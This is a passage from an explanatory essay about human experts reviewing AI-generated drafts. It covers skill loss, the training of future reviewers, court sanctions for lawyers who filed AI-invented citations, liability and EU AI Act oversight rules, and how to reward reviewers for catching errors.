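The usual explanation is the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. In a typical experiment, some participants read the pair *hot–cold* while others see *hot–c___* and fill in the second word. Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 such studies in a 2007 meta-analysis and found that producing the material improved memory by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. An average person who produced the words would therefore remember more of them than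 about 66% of those who only read them.

This evidence about memory is reliable, but much of it comes from experiments with lists of words or simple facts. A reviewer has to notice problems, such as a contract clause that gives away too much or a program that fails when two customers order at once. Remembering material better could help with that, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

In algebra experiments in the 1980s, Sweller and Cooper found that beginners often learned more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same kind of problem themselves, possibly because searching for a solution left them little attention for the method. Those worked solutions were correct and chosen to teach a method, but a machine's draft may contain errors that a beginner can't always spot.

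Careful review also involves producing part of the answer. The physician who listed three points before opening the draft about ibuprofen had to recall what a good reply should contain, while a reviewer who reads the draft first and finds it reasonable may not recall any of this.

### Who trains the next reviewers?

Today's senior reviewers mostly learned by doing junior work. Lawyers searched for precedents, developers fixed small bugs and translators wrote first drafts, while someone more experienced corrected their work. Machines now do much of this junior work, so future reviewers have fewer chances to learn from it. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem in automated factories, which depended on people who had once run the plant by hand.

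There is some evidence that firms using AI hire fewer juniors. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, a 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini, used employment records from about 285,000 US firms. After early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

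The study counted firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI, and such firms may differ from others in many ways. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm helps, but a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring beginners first. Some firms may also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, whether or not it can yet. If junior hiring recovers when borrowing gets cheaper, AI was probably a smaller part of the cause. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found minimal economic effects from chatbots up to 2024.

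A fall in junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a profession has 1,000 reviewers, each of whom trains for 8 years and then reviews for 25. It needs 40 new reviewers a year. If junior hiring falls by a fifth, the number of reviewers stays the same for eight years, because people already in training keep qualifying. After that, only 32 join each year, so the total falls to 920 after ten more years and eventually to 800. If employers increase hiring only once they notice the shortage, the extra recruits will take another eight years to train.

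Individual firms have little reason to prevent this. A firm that pays to train a junior may lose that person to a competitor, so each would rather hire people trained elsewhere. The profession may also need fewer reviewers if machines improve. Hiring figures don't show how much the remaining juniors learn, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that AI's effect on the formation of new skills is going unmeasured.

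### Can reviewing be the training?

Editors, referees and radiologists all develop judgment partly by assessing work or images they did not make. A junior who reviews 20 machine-written contracts a week sees more kinds of contract than one who drafts two. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do, and some described learning new skills while working with it. These are their own impressions, and the Turkish practice scores show how easily good assisted work can be mistaken for learning.

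Radiology is a good model for training judgment because trainees commonly write their own report on a scan before a senior radiologist corrects it. They commit to a judgment before seeing the answer and soon find out what they got wrong. Junior reviewers who approve machine drafts often see the machine's answer before forming their own, and nobody promptly corrects their mistakes.

Referees usually get little feedback, and experience doesn't seem to make them better. In a study published in 2011, Callaham and McCulloch followed nearly 1,500 referees at a medical journal over 14 years. Editors' ratings of their reviews fell slightly on average, though the referees may have become busier rather than less able.

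### Keeping in practice

The simplest remedy for skill loss is to do some of the work without AI. In 2013, US regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, according to Social Europe. In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. No trial has tested either proposal yet.

The Polish study gives little support for scheduling regular practice without AI. Its endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than most employers would schedule. If their skill really declined, that much practice did not prevent it. If it did not, the study gives no reason to schedule practice. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and kept up their detection rates, but nobody compared them with doctors who used AI all the time.

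What people practise may matter more than how often they practise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research that found automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A developer who still types code by hand could likewise get out of practice at working out why a system fails. Diagnosing a real fault without AI would probably be better practice for a reviewer than typing code.

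Doing a small share of tasks without AI adds little time. If AI halves the time a task takes, doing one task in ten without it adds 10% to the total. Checking whether an individual's skill has declined is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one in a single doctor, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations before AI is introduced and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the earlier period. Clinics would have to pool their doctors' results or test everyone on the same set of recorded cases.

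Recorded cases with known answers would also give reviewers feedback, as planted errors would. The closest evidence on whether such practice helps comes from a 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for objects that rarely appeared. After short bursts of practice with frequent objects and full feedback, people missed fewer objects when they became rare again. The practice seems to have made people more willing to report an object rather than better at seeing one, so it might help experienced reviewers who have stopped expecting faults more than beginners who can't recognise them.

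Asking reviewers to explain a change before they approve it has better support as a way of learning. In 2018 Bisra and colleagues combined 64 reports on prompting learners to explain material to themselves, and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations. Most of the learners were students, and the material was usually correct. Reviewers have to come up with the explanation themselves, because reading one written by the machine doesn't give them practice at explaining. This takes time, so a team might ask for it only when a change is risky or the reviewer is new to that part of the program.

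Software can be designed to leave more of the thinking to the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of the work to an AI assistant when they were given metacognitive feedback, which draws attention to how they are thinking. But it notes that assistants which withhold answers have so far only prevented losses and have not made people better than those who had no AI. For beginners, a firm could instead copy the radiologists. A junior lawyer would write a short memo before opening the machine's version, compare the two and have a senior colleague correct the comparison. The firm would lose the time AI could have saved on that memo, so it might do this with only one memo a week.

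## Who answers for machine output that an expert has approved?

A lawyer who signs a brief filed in court vouches for the law in it, and a judge can fine that lawyer if nobody checked it. This differs from a junior lawyer's practice memo, which may be read only by a senior colleague. In most other professions, approving work carries less personal risk. For example, a developer who approves a faulty pull request will rarely have to explain it to anyone but a manager.

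| Who approves | What the approval means | Who usually answers for a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer filing a brief in a US court | After a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the law supports the arguments | The lawyer, and often the firm |
| Physician signing a note or sending a reply | This is the physician's own record or advice | The physician and the employer, if the care was negligent |
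| Consultant delivering a report | The report is what the client paid for | The consulting firm |
| Developer approving a pull request | The change is fit to merge | The company |
| Translator certifying a document | The translation is complete and accurate | The translator or the agency |
| Editor publishing a story | The story is fit to print | The publisher, and in some countries the editor |

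The details vary by country and contract.

### From a draft brief to a $2,500 fine

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case about the payment of legal costs during an ongoing dispute, a senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger used a generative AI tool to draft and condense arguments for a brief. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the cases himself.

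Five days later the other side's lawyers pointed out invented quotations, false citations and statements of law that the cited cases did not support. The partner filed a corrected brief the next day, with a letter attributing the oversight to a paralegal's review. According to the judge's order of 1 July, Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. It still cited one decision to support the claim that people who manage an organisation almost always share its financial interests, although that decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit. When the other side objected again, the partner complained that they should have spoken to him before telling the court, and insisted that the cases supported his arguments.

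His clients won the point they were arguing, but the judge continued to look into the errors. She ordered the partner to explain who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had checked the cited text. On 13 November she fined him $2,500, which he had to pay personally. She held that a lawyer may have others check citations but can't delegate the duty to ensure they are correct.

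The court's rules normally make a firm jointly responsible for what its partners file. The judge made an exception for this firm because it had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023, adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and trained more than 200 employees. These measures did not stop the chair of the AI subcommittee. The decision gives other firms a good reason to adopt policies and train staff, but less reason to check whether anyone follows the policies.

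### Relying on somebody else's check

Other courts have dealt with lawyers who each thought a colleague was checking. In an Illinois case from December 2025, the partner who drafted a passage with ChatGPT knew other partners would review it, while lead counsel did not think his final review included checking the cases. He argued that only one of 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers found 14 that did not support what the brief said, and the court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000, as Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports.

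In California, a lawyer added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He thought his paralegal would verify them, and she thought he already had. The appeals court fined him $1,500 and said a paralegal's check would not have been enough anyway, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to do the review. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes the judges as adding that the quotations should have made him suspicious. He had not found them when he researched the same issue for the lower court, even though they stated exactly what he wanted to argue.

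Having an AI system do the checking is no defence. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. After he had filed false citations three times, the judge entered judgment because of them against his client, who had approved none of them. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs (*From Hallucination to Sanctions*, National Law Review, 2026).

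Courts have been less consistent about people who sign a colleague's work. US courts generally require a lawyer from another state to work with a local one, who also signs. In a Mississippi case, two local lawyers had drafted nothing, and one had not seen the filings before they were submitted under his signature. The judge fined each of them $1,000, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026). In a Delaware federal case, by contrast, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge found he had broken the rules but did not fine him, according to Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026).

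Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that serious consequences were much rarer when lawyers promptly admitted an error after it came to light, and more common when they shifted blame or misled the court (summarised in the Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination*, 2026). Lawyers with less to hide may find it easier to admit errors, so candour may not account for the whole difference.

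### The count, and the rules on checking

The most widely cited record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. By Vaquill's own count, 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

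The increase may be ending. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. However, recent decisions can take time to reach a database, and a separate Canadian database shows no such fall, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs AI helped to write or how many false citations went unnoticed.

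The bar's rules are stricter about who checks AI output than about how they check it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that the level of verification depends on the tool and the task, and that managers must set clear policies on AI. Under California's guidance, a lawyer must review all AI output for accuracy, including the analysis and the citations, before submitting it to a court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state that now requires court filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. It also cites a 2025 study in which research tools sold to lawyers gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those products have since changed, but a lawyer can't assume that a specialised tool removes the need to read the cases it cites.

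### Consultants and physicians

A consulting firm answers mainly to its client. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent papers and misattributed a legal quotation, as Fahn and Li recount in an article for the University of Hong Kong. The 237-page report, produced under a contract worth about A$440,000, examined an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the false references. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model but kept the report's recommendations. The refund settled what the firm owed the client, but not which employee should have checked the references.

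A physician who sends an AI-drafted reply gives the advice as their own. Suppose a patient with a sore knee takes ibuprofen on her physician's written advice and her kidneys fail. In most countries, she would have to show that the physician was less careful than a reasonable colleague and that this caused the harm. She would have a strong case if the physician could have seen a poor kidney test result by opening her record. The hospital would usually be liable too, as the employer. The same reasoning applies to a note that an AI scribe drafts and the physician signs.

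The patient might also sue the software's maker, because the program never passed the test result to the model. Such suits will become easier in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a physician's carelessness does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient. She would still have to prove that the software was defective, and the maker could argue that it sold a drafting aid whose output physicians were meant to check.

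Courts have decided few cases of this kind, as Mello and Guha noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. Physicians may therefore worry about both overruling the machine and following it, which is close to the double bind that Woods described.

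### What Article 14 asks for

The EU AI Act sets oversight rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

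Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was faulty, even though they had been trained in AI. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This may do more good, since an overseer with ten seconds per case can't do much about automation bias even if they know about it.

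These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the legal briefs, pull requests and translations that experts now review.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that people who oversee automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame. An indicator light had led them to think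 a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect, so the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

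The usual reply is that nobody will check work that has nobody's name on it. Experiments give this some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for something else, such as response speed. In an earlier study of professional pilots by the same group, telling participants they would have to account for their decisions made no difference, but those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

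Elish's criticism doesn't fit the Delaware partner well. He chose the tool, he could have read the cases, and nobody forced him to file. The paralegal whom his first letter blamed came closest to being a crumple zone, but the court refused to leave the responsibility with the paralegal. The criticism fits better when an employer chooses the system, sets the pace and expects a worker to justify the result, as some workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* had to do.

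### Paying people to find errors

Employers usually count output and seldom count the errors that reviewers catch. The software company that He and colleagues studied set its goal in merged pull requests per engineer, so a reviewer who held back a doubtful change lowered the figure. *The Verification Shift*, a note published in May 2026 by the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to rubber-stamp. The lab, a joint venture of Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong, wants firms to give reviewers incentives and hold them accountable for important errors they miss. Fahn, who co-wrote the note, goes further in his article with Li, which proposes that firms reward the detection of errors and treat catching a subtle one as a path to promotion.

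Penalties for missed errors may have to be very large to get reviewers to read what they approve. Suppose reading a draft takes five minutes, one draft in ten is faulty, a reading catches 70% of the faults, and one missed fault in five is traced back to the reviewer. Skipping the reading then raises the reviewer's chance of being blamed by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who cared only about time and blame would read the draft only if the penalty were worse than about six hours of extra work. If the machine improved until only 1% of drafts were faulty, the penalty would have to be worse than about 60 hours of extra work.

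Court fines look small compared with the cost of checking citations. Vaquill puts the median recorded fine for US lawyers at $3,000, or seven and a half hours of work at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. Checking the 58 citations in the Illinois brief for ten minutes each would take nearly ten hours. Even if a $3,000 fine were certain, it would not make that checking worthwhile, so most of the deterrent has to come from harm to a lawyer's reputation, licence and client base. Some lawyers are hard to deter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) describes one who cited an invented case after a Pennsylvania federal court had already sanctioned him for citing others. He told the judge he had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions to date.

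Rewards avoid some of these problems but are easier to game. If a firm pays for every flag, a reviewer will do best by flagging everything. Suppose it instead pays a bonus *b* for each confirmed fault and deducts *c* for each false alarm. A reviewer who thinks a draft has a probability *p* of being faulty gains by flagging it when

p > c ÷ (b + c).

If a reviewer earns a $20 bonus for each correct flag and loses $5 for each wrong one, they should flag any draft with more than a 20% chance of being faulty. The firm can adjust the two amounts to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. But somebody has to decide which flags were right, and that person needs a reason to be careful too.

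An author and a reviewer could also agree to leave easy faults in drafts and share the bonuses. Even an honest reviewer would lose money by teaching authors to avoid a common mistake. Reviewers' pay would fall as the machine improved. The reviewer in the earlier example who caught 70 faults in 1,000 outputs would earn $1,400 in bonuses, but only $140 for the same amount of reading if the machine made a tenth as many errors.

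A firm could avoid this problem by paying reviewers for the share of planted errors they catch, since that share does not depend on how many real errors there are. But reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or warn each other about them. Promotion, which Fahn and Li suggest, is harder to game than a bonus for each error caught, because a manager can consider how serious the errors were. But the manager has to understand the work well enough to tell whether a reviewer has caught a subtle error or is just being fussy.

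### When an approval means something

A reviewer needs access to the sources behind the work and enough time to check the work against them. Someone who reviews sixty letters an hour has a minute for each, which may be enough to spot a misspelt name but not to read a patient's record. A partner checking a consultant's report needs the cited papers as well as the list of references.

Reviewers need to be competent to judge the claims they approve, so someone who can judge only part of a draft should be able to approve that part and pass the rest to someone else. Reviewers also need the power to reject work without having to win an argument with a manager each time or work late to make up the delay. An employer can test this by looking at how often reviewers reject work and what happens to them when they do. A year without rejections may mean that the drafts are excellent, so the employer could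 plant errors to check whether reviewers are able and willing to reject bad work.

If one of these conditions is missing, much of the responsibility for a missed error belongs to whoever set the deadline, withheld the source or chose the reviewer. The reviewer still has a duty to report the problem rather than sign. The Delaware partner seems to have had the sources, the competence and the power to refuse, and he could have asked for more time if he needed it, so it was fair to fine him for not reading the cases. If a clerk had to approve a letter every minute, a fine would probably not get the letters read.
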